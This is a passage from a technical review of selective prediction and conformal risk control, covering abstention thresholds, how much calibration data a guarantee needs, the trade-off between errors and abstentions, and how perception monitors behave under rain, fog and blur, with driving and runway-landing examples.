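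Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, draw a similar distinction between limiting the average loss over all cases, with abstentions counted as zero, and limiting the average loss per case acted on. A limit over all cases suits an operator with a fixed budget for damage. However, a limit of 0.01 over 1,000 scenes allows 10 errors, so a system that acted on only 20 scenes could be wrong in half of them. A limit per case acted on rules this out when the batch is large. In a batch of one, the two quantities are the same.

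The method gives each new input a nonnegative number E, called an "e-value", constructed so that loss × E averages at most 1. If the system acts only when E is at least 1/α, the loss from acting never exceeds α × loss × E, which averages at most α. This limits the average loss over all cases. Limiting the average loss among only the cases acted on requires a more elaborate procedure that uses the whole batch.

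### Guarantees for a single answer

Many systems have to commit to one label. Whether the top label is right doesn't depend on the prediction-set threshold, so an engineer can reduce the selective risk only by changing which inputs the system accepts. This makes the mathematics harder, because conformal risk control, the general method that Xu and colleagues adapt, needs a loss that moves in one direction as the threshold changes. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, show why the loss here can move in either direction. They subtract the target α from the error of each accepted answer (1 if wrong, 0 if right), so a wrong answer contributes 1 − α and a right answer contributes −α. A stricter acceptance threshold lowers the total when it removes a wrong answer and raises it when it removes a right one.

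Lin and Dong's guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set. They tested their method on two question-answering datasets with a target error rate of 15%. The language models answered 46.2% of the questions in one dataset and 58.7% in the other, and 14.3% and 13.8% of those answers were wrong. A method with a finite-sample guarantee answered about 6 and 7 percentage points fewer questions. The error rates of 14.3% and 13.8% are averages, so the rate could still exceed 15% for an individual calibration set, and a system calibrated once relies on a single set.

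An older method, published by Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017, directly controls the selective risk, keeping it below the user's target with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. For a given acceptance threshold, the method uses the number of accepted calibration cases and the number of errors among them to compute an upper confidence limit for the true error rate among accepted cases. The threshold passes if this limit is below the target. With 8 errors in 400 accepted cases, for example, the observed error rate is 2% and the 95% upper limit is about 3.6%, so the target would have to be above 3.6% for the threshold to pass.

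If an engineer tries a hundred thresholds, one of them may pass by luck. Learn then Test, a framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues, tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that its risk is too high, and accepts the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. It can correct for the number of tests, or it can start with the strictest threshold, loosen it step by step and stop at the first failure, which needs no correction. Neither variant requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold loosens.

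Mehrtens and colleagues recommend this approach over singletons for anyone who wants higher accuracy on the accepted cases. In their tests, the accuracy it could guarantee rose at first as the system abstained more, then fell because too few accepted calibration images remained to support a high guarantee.

A system can also meet any error limit by hardly ever acting. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) therefore certifies an upper limit on selective risk and a lower limit on the acting rate together, and its procedure reports "infeasible" if no threshold meets both. A standard safety margin on the risk grows in proportion to 1/π, where π is the minimum acting rate. Yu and Liu's margin accounts for how much the losses vary and grows in proportion to 1/√π, so at a minimum acting rate of 4% the factor is 5 instead of 25. On COCO,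 a set of everyday photographs in which the model labels every pixel, their method could certify acting rates 22 percentage points higher than the standard method could. On ADE20K, another image dataset, the standard method did better.

### How much calibration data a guarantee needs

Selective Conformal Risk Control needs at least ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 accepted calibration cases. With m accepted cases, the allowed total loss is (m + 1)α − 1. With fewer cases than the minimum, this is negative, and no prediction set can achieve a negative loss. The high-probability approach needs about three times as many accepted cases for 95% confidence, even if none of them is an error.

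| Target error rate | Accepted cases for a guarantee on average | Accepted cases for 95% confidence, with no errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 2,995,731 |

Only accepted cases count toward the required sample, so at an acting rate of 40%, a target error rate of one in a million takes about 2.5 million labeled scenes for a guarantee that holds on average and 7.5 million for one that holds with 95% confidence. These should be separate scenes, not successive frames of one drive. The labels would also have to be almost perfect. If annotators mislabel one scene in 1,000, a million accepted cases include about 1,000 correct decisions recorded as errors, and no choice of threshold can separate them from real errors.

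Calibrating on only the minimum number of accepted cases is also a bad choice. With exactly 9,999 accepted cases and a target of one in 10,000, the procedure can't allow a single miss among them. The prediction sets must be large enough to include the recorded label of even the strangest accepted calibration example, and that label may be wrong.

Even these targets are modest for a vehicle. A camera module that classifies ten frames a second makes 10,000 decisions in under 17 minutes. At one error per million decisions, it would still make an error about every 28 hours on average. Calibration can realistically support error rates of around one in a hundred or one in a thousand per decision. Any claim of much greater safety needs other evidence, such as evidence that most single-frame errors don't affect how the car moves.

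More calibration data also make the result more predictable. If the system accepts only 400 of 1,000 calibration examples, the typical range for a 90% target widens from 88–92% to about 87–93% for the accepted cases. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) notes that the Beta distribution behind these ranges relates the target level, the size of the calibration set, the margin of error and the failure probability, so a user can fix any three and compute the fourth.

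### Errors that concentrate at night

A limit on selective risk applies to the average over all the cases in which the system acts, so the error rate can be much higher in some groups of cases. Suppose a car acts on 360 day scenes and 40 night scenes and makes 20 errors, so its selective risk is 5%. If 14 of the errors happen at night, the car is wrong in 35% of the night scenes in which it acts and in fewer than 2% of the day scenes. Mehrtens and colleagues found the same pattern in coverage. Their prediction sets for skin images met the target overall, but they contained the true label more often than the target for harmless moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma.

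The obvious remedy is to calibrate separately for day and night, as mentioned earlier, which also makes each guarantee independent of how common night driving is. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this approach on multiple-choice questions grouped by subject and difficulty. With a single threshold for all questions, the models exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups shifted. With separate thresholds, two of the three models never exceeded it in 500 trials on one of the two question sets, but the acting rate was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. On a harder question set, the models either stopped answering or, in one case, still exceeded the limit slightly.

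Each group needs more accepted cases if the guarantees are to hold for all groups at once. Salem and colleagues' correction allows each of five groups a 1% failure probability to keep the total at 5%. For a target of one error in 100, each group then needs at least 459 accepted cases with no errors, up from 299. Mehrtens and colleagues add that collecting a separate calibration set for every combination of attributes may be impossible for rare conditions, and that anyone with that much data might do better to train the classifier on it.

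Small groups are a particular problem in Salem and colleagues' method because a group with fewer than 30 calibration examples gets no threshold of its own. The method instead tests its cases against the threshold of the larger group that contains it. Even when a group has a threshold, the method retests any case that fails it against the larger group's threshold. A car could therefore reject a scene as too uncertain under the rule for night driving, then accept it under the rule for all scenes. The guarantee at that level averages over whatever mixture of day and night scenes remains. An engineer who wants a guarantee for all night driving should make the night threshold final and have the car abstain at night if there are too few examples to set one.

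Group-conditional calibration also does not help with groups that nobody has defined. When Salem and colleagues removed difficulty from their grouping and kept the rest, the violation rate went back to 11%, the same as with a single threshold. Similarly, if a car's errors concentrate in scenes with low sun on wet asphalt, and the calibration data record neither condition, separate thresholds for day and night will not reveal the problem. Group-conditional calibration also does not help when conditions within a group change after calibration, for instance when the night camera's lens gets dirty.

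## How many abstentions does a lower error rate cost?

A lower error limit usually makes a system abstain more often, including in many cases where the classifier's answer was right. The number of extra abstentions depends mainly on how well the classifier's scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How α changes the abstention rate

The nine invented camera frames below form a small calibration set. The classifier's top label is correct in seven of them, so its error rate is 22%. In frames 8 and 9, the second label is correct.

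| Frame | Leading label | Second label | Leading label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | yes |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | yes |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.07 | yes |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.12 | yes |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.19 | yes |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.27 | yes |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.34 | yes |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.18 | no |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.41 | no |

With nine examples, α = 0.10 allows no misses among them, and each increase of 0.10 in α allows one more. The lowest probability given to a true label is 0.18, in frame 8, so at α = 0.10 the prediction sets keep every label with a probability of at least 0.18. The next table applies the threshold for each α to the same nine frames.

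| α | Threshold τ | Singletons | Two labels | Empty | Wrong singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Lowering α from 0.20 to 0.10 halves the number of singletons. The system now also abstains on frames 5 to 8, which prevents an error on frame 8 but adds three false alarms.

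Raising α above the classifier's error rate also reduces the number of singletons. The leading label alone is right 78% of the time, but at α = 0.30 the sets are calibrated to contain the true label only about 70% of the time. Coverage can fall that far only if the method removes leading labels, which leaves some sets empty. With the simple score and a large calibration set, the share of empty sets is at least about α minus the error rate.

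*Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports a test of a two-label classifier on breast cancer data with a target coverage of 80%. Almost 19% of the prediction sets were empty, none contained both labels, and very few of the single-label sets were wrong. The abstentions came from the loose α of 0.2, not from difficult patients. At α = 0.05, no more than about 5% of the sets could have been empty, although some might have contained both labels.

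Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, therefore considers setting α above the model's error rate rarely useful. For a 93% accurate model, the useful values run from 0 to 0.07. That advice suits people who want informative prediction sets, but an abstention rule can benefit from a larger α. At α = 0.30, the system in the table acts on seven frames without error, though it is then only applying a confidence threshold of 0.62, which an engineer could set and test directly.

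Two values of α can also give the same acting rate. In the table, the system acts on frames 1 to 4 at both α = 0.10 and α = 0.60. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found such pairs in their tests and recommend the smaller α, which has the lower error rate. The smaller α also gives the fallback more information, since each of the five declined frames has two candidate labels at α = 0.10 and none at α = 0.60.

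Some acting rates cannot be reached at any α. In one of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier that compared each case with its nearest known example produced singletons for at most about 40% of cases, whatever the α, so the singleton rule abstained on at least about 60%. A different nonconformity score can help. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a score designed to produce more singletons at the same coverage, balanced against keeping the average set small.

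### The risk-coverage curve

To see the whole trade-off, an engineer can sort test inputs by confidence, lower the acceptance threshold step by step, and plot the selective risk against the acting rate. The result is the risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" has its selective-prediction meaning, the acting rate.

In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) plot this curve for a network that labels about 95% of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly. At an acting rate of 80%, its selective risk is about 0.5%. Out of 1,000 images, it would make about 50 errors if it acted on all of them and about 4 if it acted on 800. The 200 abstentions therefore prevent about 46 errors, or one for every four or five abstentions. The other 154 or so are false alarms.

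Further reductions in the error rate tend to require more abstentions per prevented error. In the same study, an ImageNet classifier was 95% accurate when it acted on 80% of images and 99% accurate when it acted on 47%. Per 1,000 images, that is 40 errors at the higher acting rate and about 5 at the lower one. The 330 extra abstentions prevent about 35 errors, which is more than nine abstentions for each prevented error.

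A classifier's accuracy determines the best possible curve. If a classifier is right 78% of the time and its score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, the system can act on up to 78% of inputs without error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real classifiers fall short of this ideal. They attribute the gap to inputs whose true label is inherently uncertain, models too weak for the task, poor ranking, limited data, and practical problems such as imperfect training or distribution shift. A better confidence score mainly reduces the part of the gap caused by poor ranking.

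When a model can abstain, how well its confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones can matter more than its accuracy. Galil and colleagues give the example of two models that predict stock prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor who ignores model B's 0.4 predictions never makes a mistake, while an investor using model A cannot identify the 5% of predictions that are wrong.

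### Why one number cannot describe a threshold

Two common measures each summarize this behavior in a single number. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all acting rates, so lower is better. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), as used here, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

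The following table compares three classifiers that each get two of nine frames wrong. Classifier P is from the earlier table, and its errors have the two lowest confidence scores. Classifier Q's errors have the third- and ninth-highest scores, and classifier R's have the fifth- and seventh-highest.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, acting on 4 of 9 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Selective risk, acting on 6 of 9 | 0% | 17% | 17% |
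| Selective risk, acting on 8 of 9 | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Selective risk, acting on all 9 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| AURC | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Q and R have the same accuracy and the same AUROC, but R is better for a cautious system that acts on four frames and Q is better for one that acts on eight. AUROC doesn't show this difference because it averages over all thresholds, while a deployed system uses one at a time. AUROC also doesn't depend on how many errors the classifier makes, so a poor classifier can have an excellent AUROC.

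AURC does take accuracy into account, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it gives too much weight to errors with high confidence. For example, Q's error at third place raises the selective risk at every acting rate from there on, most of all where the system accepts few frames. Traub and colleagues instead propose averaging the share of all inputs on which the system acts and is wrong. By that measure, Q and R tie at 0.10. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, changing the measure substantially altered the rankings on five.

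Choosing a model by its accuracy or AURC can lead a buyer to the wrong one. Among the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But it could not exceed 95% accuracy at any acting rate, while ViT-B/32-SAM did so at every acting rate below 50%. For a system with a fixed accuracy requirement, Galil and colleagues recommend comparing the largest acting rate at which each model meets the requirement.

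Researchers disagree about whether recalibration improves the curve. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all the raw scores by one number before the softmax step. This can change how inputs rank by their top softmax value, although it never changes the order of the labels for a single input. Suppose one image has a single rival label whose raw score is 1 point below the top, and another has three rival labels, each 2.2 points below. Their top softmax values are 0.73 and 0.75. After division by 2, they are 0.62 and 0.50, so the first image now ranks higher. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling consistently improved the ranking on ImageNet. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that recalibration of this kind has little effect on the gap, because it rarely changes the ranking much. ImageNet's 1,000 labels probably allow more such changes than the few labels used for a road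 camera.

### Chow's rule with real costs

The curve shows which combinations of errors and abstentions are possible, and choosing between them requires costs. If an error costs 100, a stop costs 2 and the leading label is right with probability p, Chow's rule tells the system to act when

100 × (1 − p) ≤ 2, so p ≥ 0.98

With these costs, preventing one error is worth up to 50 stops. If the system acted in 50 scenes, each with a 0.98 probability that acting is correct, it would make one error on average. Stopping in all 50 would therefore prevent one error and cause 49 false alarms on average. An operator who thinks that is too many false alarms has probably set the cost of a stop too low.

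The 2% threshold applies to each scene, not to the average over accepted scenes. Keeping the selective risk at 2% is therefore not enough, because the least certain accepted scenes could still have a much higher error rate. When the ImageNet classifier's acting rate rises from 47% to 80%, its selective risk rises from 1% to 5%, but about 11% of the labels on the added images are wrong. With the costs above, acting on the 330 images added per 1,000 would cost about 3,500, and abstaining on them would cost 660.

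The rule also assumes that every stop has the same consequences and always prevents the error. On a road, the consequences of a stop and of an error both depend on where the car is and what surrounds it. The figures below are invented, but the differences between the situations are realistic.

| Situation | Cost of an error | Cost of a stop | Act when p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty side street | 100 | 2 | 0.98 |
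| Side street beside a school | 1,000 | 2 | 0.998 |
| Motorway, truck close behind | 100 | 20 | 0.80 |
| On a railway crossing | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In a scene with p = 0.90, acting has an expected loss of 10 on both the empty side street and the motorway. The car should stop on the side street, where stopping has a lower expected loss than acting, and continue on the motorway, where stopping has a higher one. No single threshold produces both decisions. On the railway crossing, stopping is as bad as the error it would prevent, so the car should always keep moving.

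A designer can set a separate threshold for each situation, but the car then has to recognize the situation, often with the same sensors whose output is in doubt. The consequences of a stop can also depend on things the car cannot detect, such as how many other vehicles are waiting for the same human assistants. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues similarly note that, for classifiers in general, the highest tolerable abstention rate may be quite low if every declined case goes to an expensive expert and errors are not catastrophic.

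### Learning the thresholds

*Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to search for the balance between errors and abstentions. Its method, conformalized abstention policy (CAP), lets a language model respond to a multiple-choice question with a single answer, a set of answers, or an abstention. CAP computes two thresholds from the calibration scores, the first for a miscoverage level α and the second for a smaller level β. It then compares one minus the highest answer probability with these thresholds. CAP favors a single answer if the value is below the first threshold, a set if it is between the two, and an abstention if it is above the second. The choice is partly random, with probabilities that change smoothly around the thresholds.

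The training minimizes the following cost:

cost = (1 − accuracy) + λ₁ × average set size + λ₂ × abstention rate − λ₃ × acting rate − λ₄ × diversity

The last term rewards a mix of the three options. The designers choose the weights λ₁ to λ₄. The paper uses "coverage" for the acting rate in this formula, so no term directly measures whether the sets contain the right answer. The acting rate is one minus the abstention rate, so the second and third weights both penalize abstention.

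CAP finds α and β with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. A small neural network gives a mean and a spread for each, and the algorithm uses these to draw a pair of values at random. It computes the thresholds, runs the questions, and takes the negative of the cost as the reward. It then adjusts the network to make pairs with higher rewards more likely, and repeats.

Tayebati and colleagues tested CAP on five text benchmarks and five that combine images with text, using models with up to 34 billion parameters. They compared it with the simple score and with the score that adds up label probabilities. These are the averages over five benchmarks for LLaVA-v1.6-34B, which handles images and text.

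| | Simple score | Summed score | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 84.9% | 86.6% |
| Reported coverage (target 90%) | 90.3% | 96.9% | 93.4% |
| Average set size | 1.38 | 2.47 | 1.86 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The gains were not uniform. On a summarization benchmark, the accuracy of Qwen-14B was 57.6% with CAP and 64.2% with the simple score.

The coverage figures are not comparable. For CAP, Tayebati and colleagues also count abstentions that avoid a wrong guess toward coverage, so the method can raise its reported coverage by declining hard questions. They criticize the simple score for sometimes falling slightly short of 90%, but Boman points out that a correctly implemented conformal method misses its target only by chance. Their main tables omit the abstention rate, so readers cannot work out how many abstentions it took to prevent each error.

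Another problem is that the training procedure, as described, calculates the reward on test questions, which can make the results look better than they would be on new ones. Tuning α and β on labeled questions also undermines the standard proof of coverage, and Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies may overfit and distort the guarantee. CAP also doesn't account for costs that vary between questions, because it applies one pair of thresholds to all the questions in a training round and uses the same weights in the cost formula for every question.

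### Learning the predictor and the selector together

In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) train a single network to predict a number, put an interval around it, and decide whether to abstain. Their method, SelPI, extends SelectiveNet's joint training to intervals. One selector learns where the interval is likely to miss the true value, and another learns where the point estimate is likely to be poor. The system acts only if both accept the input. Each selector has its own target acting rate. If each accepts 85% of inputs, at least 70% must pass both, and the training penalizes the selectors if their rejections overlap too little to reach that level. Other parts of the network learn from all the inputs, to keep the network from specializing too early in the easy ones.

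Abstaining when the interval is wide, as the singleton rule does when a set is large, tends to keep narrow intervals that are wrong, because a wider interval is more likely to contain the true value. For a car, such a narrow interval might place a pedestrian between 30 and 32 meters away when she is at 20. Rubi and Katz found that width was a reasonable guide to large errors in the point estimate, with an AUROC of 0.72 across 18 tabular datasets. For identifying intervals that miss the true value, the AUROC of width was 0.38, which is worse than random, while that of SelPI's interval selector was 0.79.

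At an acting rate of about 70%, SelPI's accepted intervals missed the true value 5.4% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the same predictor with a width threshold, but they were about 9% wider. On a score that penalizes both width and misses, SelPI did better on all 20 datasets, including two image datasets, and closed a median of 87% of the gap to a perfect selector. At an acting rate of about 55%, the typical error of its point estimates was 31% lower than that of a similar model that answered every time.

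Joint training contributed to the result. When Rubi and Katz froze the predictor and trained only a selector, performance fell on 15 of the 18 tabular datasets, by a median of 5.6%. The advantage over a width threshold nearly disappeared where error size varied little between inputs. In estimating ages from photographs, SelPI closed only 8% of the gap, and SelectiveNet's point estimates were more accurate by 1.3 to 1.5 years.

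SelPI's accepted intervals have no finite-sample guarantee, and its selectors reject inputs that are hard to predict, regardless of how serious an error would be. As a next step, Rubi and Katz suggest training the selector on the consequences of acting. Each target acting rate also needs its own trained network, so an operator cannot simply loosen a threshold when stopping would have worse consequences. The two papers do not test SelPI or CAP on a robot or a vehicle. Both methods are tested on fixed collections of questions, images or records, where an abstention never changes what the system encounters next.

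## Do perception modules decline at the right moments when their sensors degrade?

Rain on a camera lens changes both the images and how often a classifier mislabels them. A perception module should then abstain more often, mainly on the frames it would get wrong. In tests, abstention rates usually rise as images get worse, but there is much less evidence that modules abstain on the right frames. Coverage also often falls below its target.

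### A separate threshold for abstention

Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, built a system with two thresholds for this problem. Its nonconformity score is −log p, where p is the label's softmax probability. A label with a probability of 0.90 scores about 0.1, and one at 0.30 scores about 1.2. This score ranks the calibration examples in the same order as the simple score, one minus the probability, so both give the same prediction sets. They calculate the conformal threshold in the usual way.

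The abstention threshold is the new part. Kumar and colleagues try many values on the calibration set and keep the one that maximizes

true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the system abstains. The false-positive rate is the share of all other cases in which it abstains. In use, the system abstains when −log p exceeds the chosen threshold. The paper does not specify which label's probability p is when the true label is unknown. If p is the probability of the most likely label, the rule is an ordinary confidence threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.5 makes the system abstain whenever that probability is below about 0.61.

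Maximizing the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates also determines how many false alarms the procedure accepts to catch one more bad frame. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration frames should trigger an abstention. Catching one more of them raises the true-positive rate by 1/100, while one more false alarm raises the false-positive rate by 1/900, so the procedure accepts up to nine false alarms per additional catch. If 500 frames should trigger an abstention, it accepts only one. Chow's rule bases this ratio on the consequences of errors and stops, but here it depends on the mix of frames in the calibration set.

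The coverage guarantee does not apply to the abstention threshold, which is the value that worked best on one calibration set. It also does not apply to the accepted frames taken by themselves.

### Results under synthetic rain, fog, snow and blur

Kumar and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), ImageNet and ModelNet40 (3D object models). The 3D models substituted for data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They added synthetic rain, fog, snow and motion blur at increasing strengths. The target coverage was 90%.

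| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average set size, smallest to largest | 1.9 to 6.8 | 8.8 to 21.1 | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Highest abstention rate | 58% (motion blur) | 63.4% (rain) | 46% (rain) |
| AUC, moderate to heavy degradation | 0.77 to 0.93 | 0.96 to 0.995 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

The prediction sets grew as the images got worse, as they should, but not enough. Under motion blur, coverage on CIFAR-100 fell from 92.3% to 77.2%, so the sets missed the true label at more than twice the target rate α. On ModelNet40, coverage fell to about 84.5%. Only ImageNet in fog stayed at 90% or above throughout. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports coverage above 90%.

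The abstract also describes abstention as rising from 13.5% to 63.4% with the severity of the conditions, but no single system showed that rise. The lower figure is the smallest rate on ModelNet40, and the higher one is the largest on ImageNet. On ImageNet, abstention was already about 50% at baseline and rose by roughly 13 percentage points in the worst conditions. The response was clearer on CIFAR-100, where abstention rose from 27% to 58% under motion blur.

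The AUC in the table is the AUROC described earlier, here measuring how well the system separates cases that call for abstention from those that don't. Kumar and colleagues never define those cases, so the value of 0.995 is hard to interpret. The task can hardly have been to tell heavy rain from baseline images, because a threshold that rejects about 50% of baseline images and 63.4% of rainy ones limits the AUC for that task to about 0.82. The test may have used the probability assigned to the true label, which would make a high AUC easy to reach, but a system in use doesn't know the true label.

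The paper reports no error rate for the accepted images, so it is unclear whether the system declined the images it would have mislabeled. The images show single objects, not driving scenes, and no vehicle acted on the outputs. Abstaining on half of the inputs is an inconvenience in a photo classifier but might leave a car unable to drive.

### Why a change in conditions breaks the guarantee

Blurred images are not exchangeable with the sharp images used for calibration. Blur tends to lower the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, so that label's score tends to rank near the top of the calibration scores. It often exceeds the threshold, and the prediction set then leaves out the true label. The car cannot measure the resulting loss of coverage because it doesn't have the true labels.

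Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured how much coverage can drop in tasks other than perception. They compared 12 methods that put intervals around predicted numbers, using seven engineering datasets and a coverage target of 95%. When the calibration and test data came from the same conditions, the conformal intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. For the 11 methods that always give an interval, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% under conditions missing from the calibration data, such as a power plant's hottest hours.

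### Reweighting the calibration examples

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble current conditions. The weight of an input x is

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_cal(x)

where p_cal(x) is the probability density of x in the calibration data and p_use(x) is its density in use. Suppose the calibration set has 900 day frames and 100 night frames, but the car now does half its driving at night. A day frame gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a night frame gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each night frame therefore counts as much as nine day frames. The threshold is the score at which the running total of weights, from the lowest score upward, reaches a share 1 − α of the whole. The new frame's own weight is part of that whole and counts as an infinitely high score.

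Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted frames are equivalent to only about 360 equally weighted ones. If the calibration set had 999 day frames and one night frame, a new night frame would account for a third of the total weight. No finite threshold could then cover 90% of the weight, so the prediction set would include every label. A system that acts only when the set contains a single label would abstain, which is reasonable for a car with almost no nighttime calibration data.

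The guarantee returns only under three demanding assumptions: the weights are exact, every kind of input that occurs in use could also have occurred during calibration, and a given input has the same probability of each true label as it did during calibration.

Fog can violate all of the assumptions behind reweighting. Engineers usually estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from current ones. This requires a batch of current inputs, which a car that has just entered a fog bank doesn't have. Dense fog may also produce images unlike any in the calibration set. Finally, a faint gray shape that is nearly always a shadow in clear weather may more often be a pedestrian in fog. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because the image is the same and only the probability that it shows a pedestrian has changed.

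Lawal and colleagues tested a weighted method on five datasets where the new inputs lay beyond the range of the old ones, and it abstained on 98% of the points. Using exact weights instead of estimated ones didn't make it abstain less, so the cause was the lack of relevant calibration data. The few intervals it did give were not always reliable. On a dataset of concrete strengths, only 67% of them contained the true value.

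In the other two datasets, the inputs mostly stayed within their old range, but their relation to the true value changed. One covered a low-cost air-quality sensor from autumn into winter, when cold and ageing changed how its readings related to the true values. The reported averages imply that the method abstained on only about half the points in these two datasets. A worn camera sensor might likewise produce familiar-looking images that the classifier mislabels, and the problem would be hard to detect from the weights.

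A system can avoid estimating weights by adjusting α as it discovers errors, but this requires prompt feedback, which a motion planner gets more readily than a classifier.

### Confident labels for unfamiliar objects

A new kind of object causes a different problem. Suppose a classifier knows only vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, and a loose horse appears on the road. The invented raw scores below show how the horse could get the same result as an ordinary car.

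| | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Top softmax value | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.98 | vehicle |
| Horse | −4 | −8 | −9 | 0.98 | vehicle |

The horse matches every class poorly, but softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, and those differences are the same for both objects. The horse's set is not empty, so it gives no sign of novelty, and lowering α can only add more wrong labels. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the horse, since every calibration example had one of the three known labels.

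The car therefore needs a separate novelty detector, which measures how unusual the input is rather than how the known labels compare. An energy score, for example, uses the overall size of the raw scores, which differs greatly between the car and the horse. Other detectors use the input's distance from the training examples, as Shin and Kim's does, or properties of the image itself.

An engineer can calibrate the rejection threshold on familiar images with the same counting argument as before, so that the detector rejects at most a share α of them. This doesn't guarantee how many novel objects the detector will catch. Novelty also isn't the same as error, since a network can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*.

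Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. A flight-position monitor checks that the aircraft's position and orientation are within the range expected on an approach. An image monitor compares each image's brightness, color saturation, visual complexity and amount of edges with those of the training images. A network monitor rejects detections whose raw scores lie outside the ranges found for correct detections. None of the monitors uses conformal prediction. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The rates below are calculated from the shares they report.

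| Monitor | Share of images rejected | Error rate among rejected images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Flight position | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Network | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the network's errors, but they also rejected so many good images that the selective risk barely fell. Rejecting images at random would have left it at 20.2%, and the image monitor barely improved on that. The network monitor was the most selective of the three.

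The results changed when Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. At the lightest noise level, the image monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, including every one the network got wrong and nearly all of the 68% it got right. At the heaviest noise level, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the network monitor caught only about 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the network is also sensitive to whatever disturbs the network. The image monitor missed errors too, about 85% of them under medium frosted-glass blur.

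The two monitors therefore complement each other, but Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes another way to reject faulty outputs during landing. It adapts a satellite navigation check that tests whether redundant measurements agree, and applies it to estimates of the aircraft's position from runway images.

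### Conformal boxes for runways and railway signals

Conformal studies of runway detection have so far focused on locating the runway. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, and a conformal method can enlarge the box so that it contains the whole object at a chosen rate. This matters for landing because the next processing step searches the box for the runway's corners, and estimates of the aircraft's position become unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible.

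*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the bounding boxes from two runway detectors. The original boxes overlapped the runways well but almost never contained them completely. With α = 0.3, which sets a target of 70%, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, and their sides were on average only 11% to 16% longer. That target is loose, and about one box in four still cut off part of the runway.

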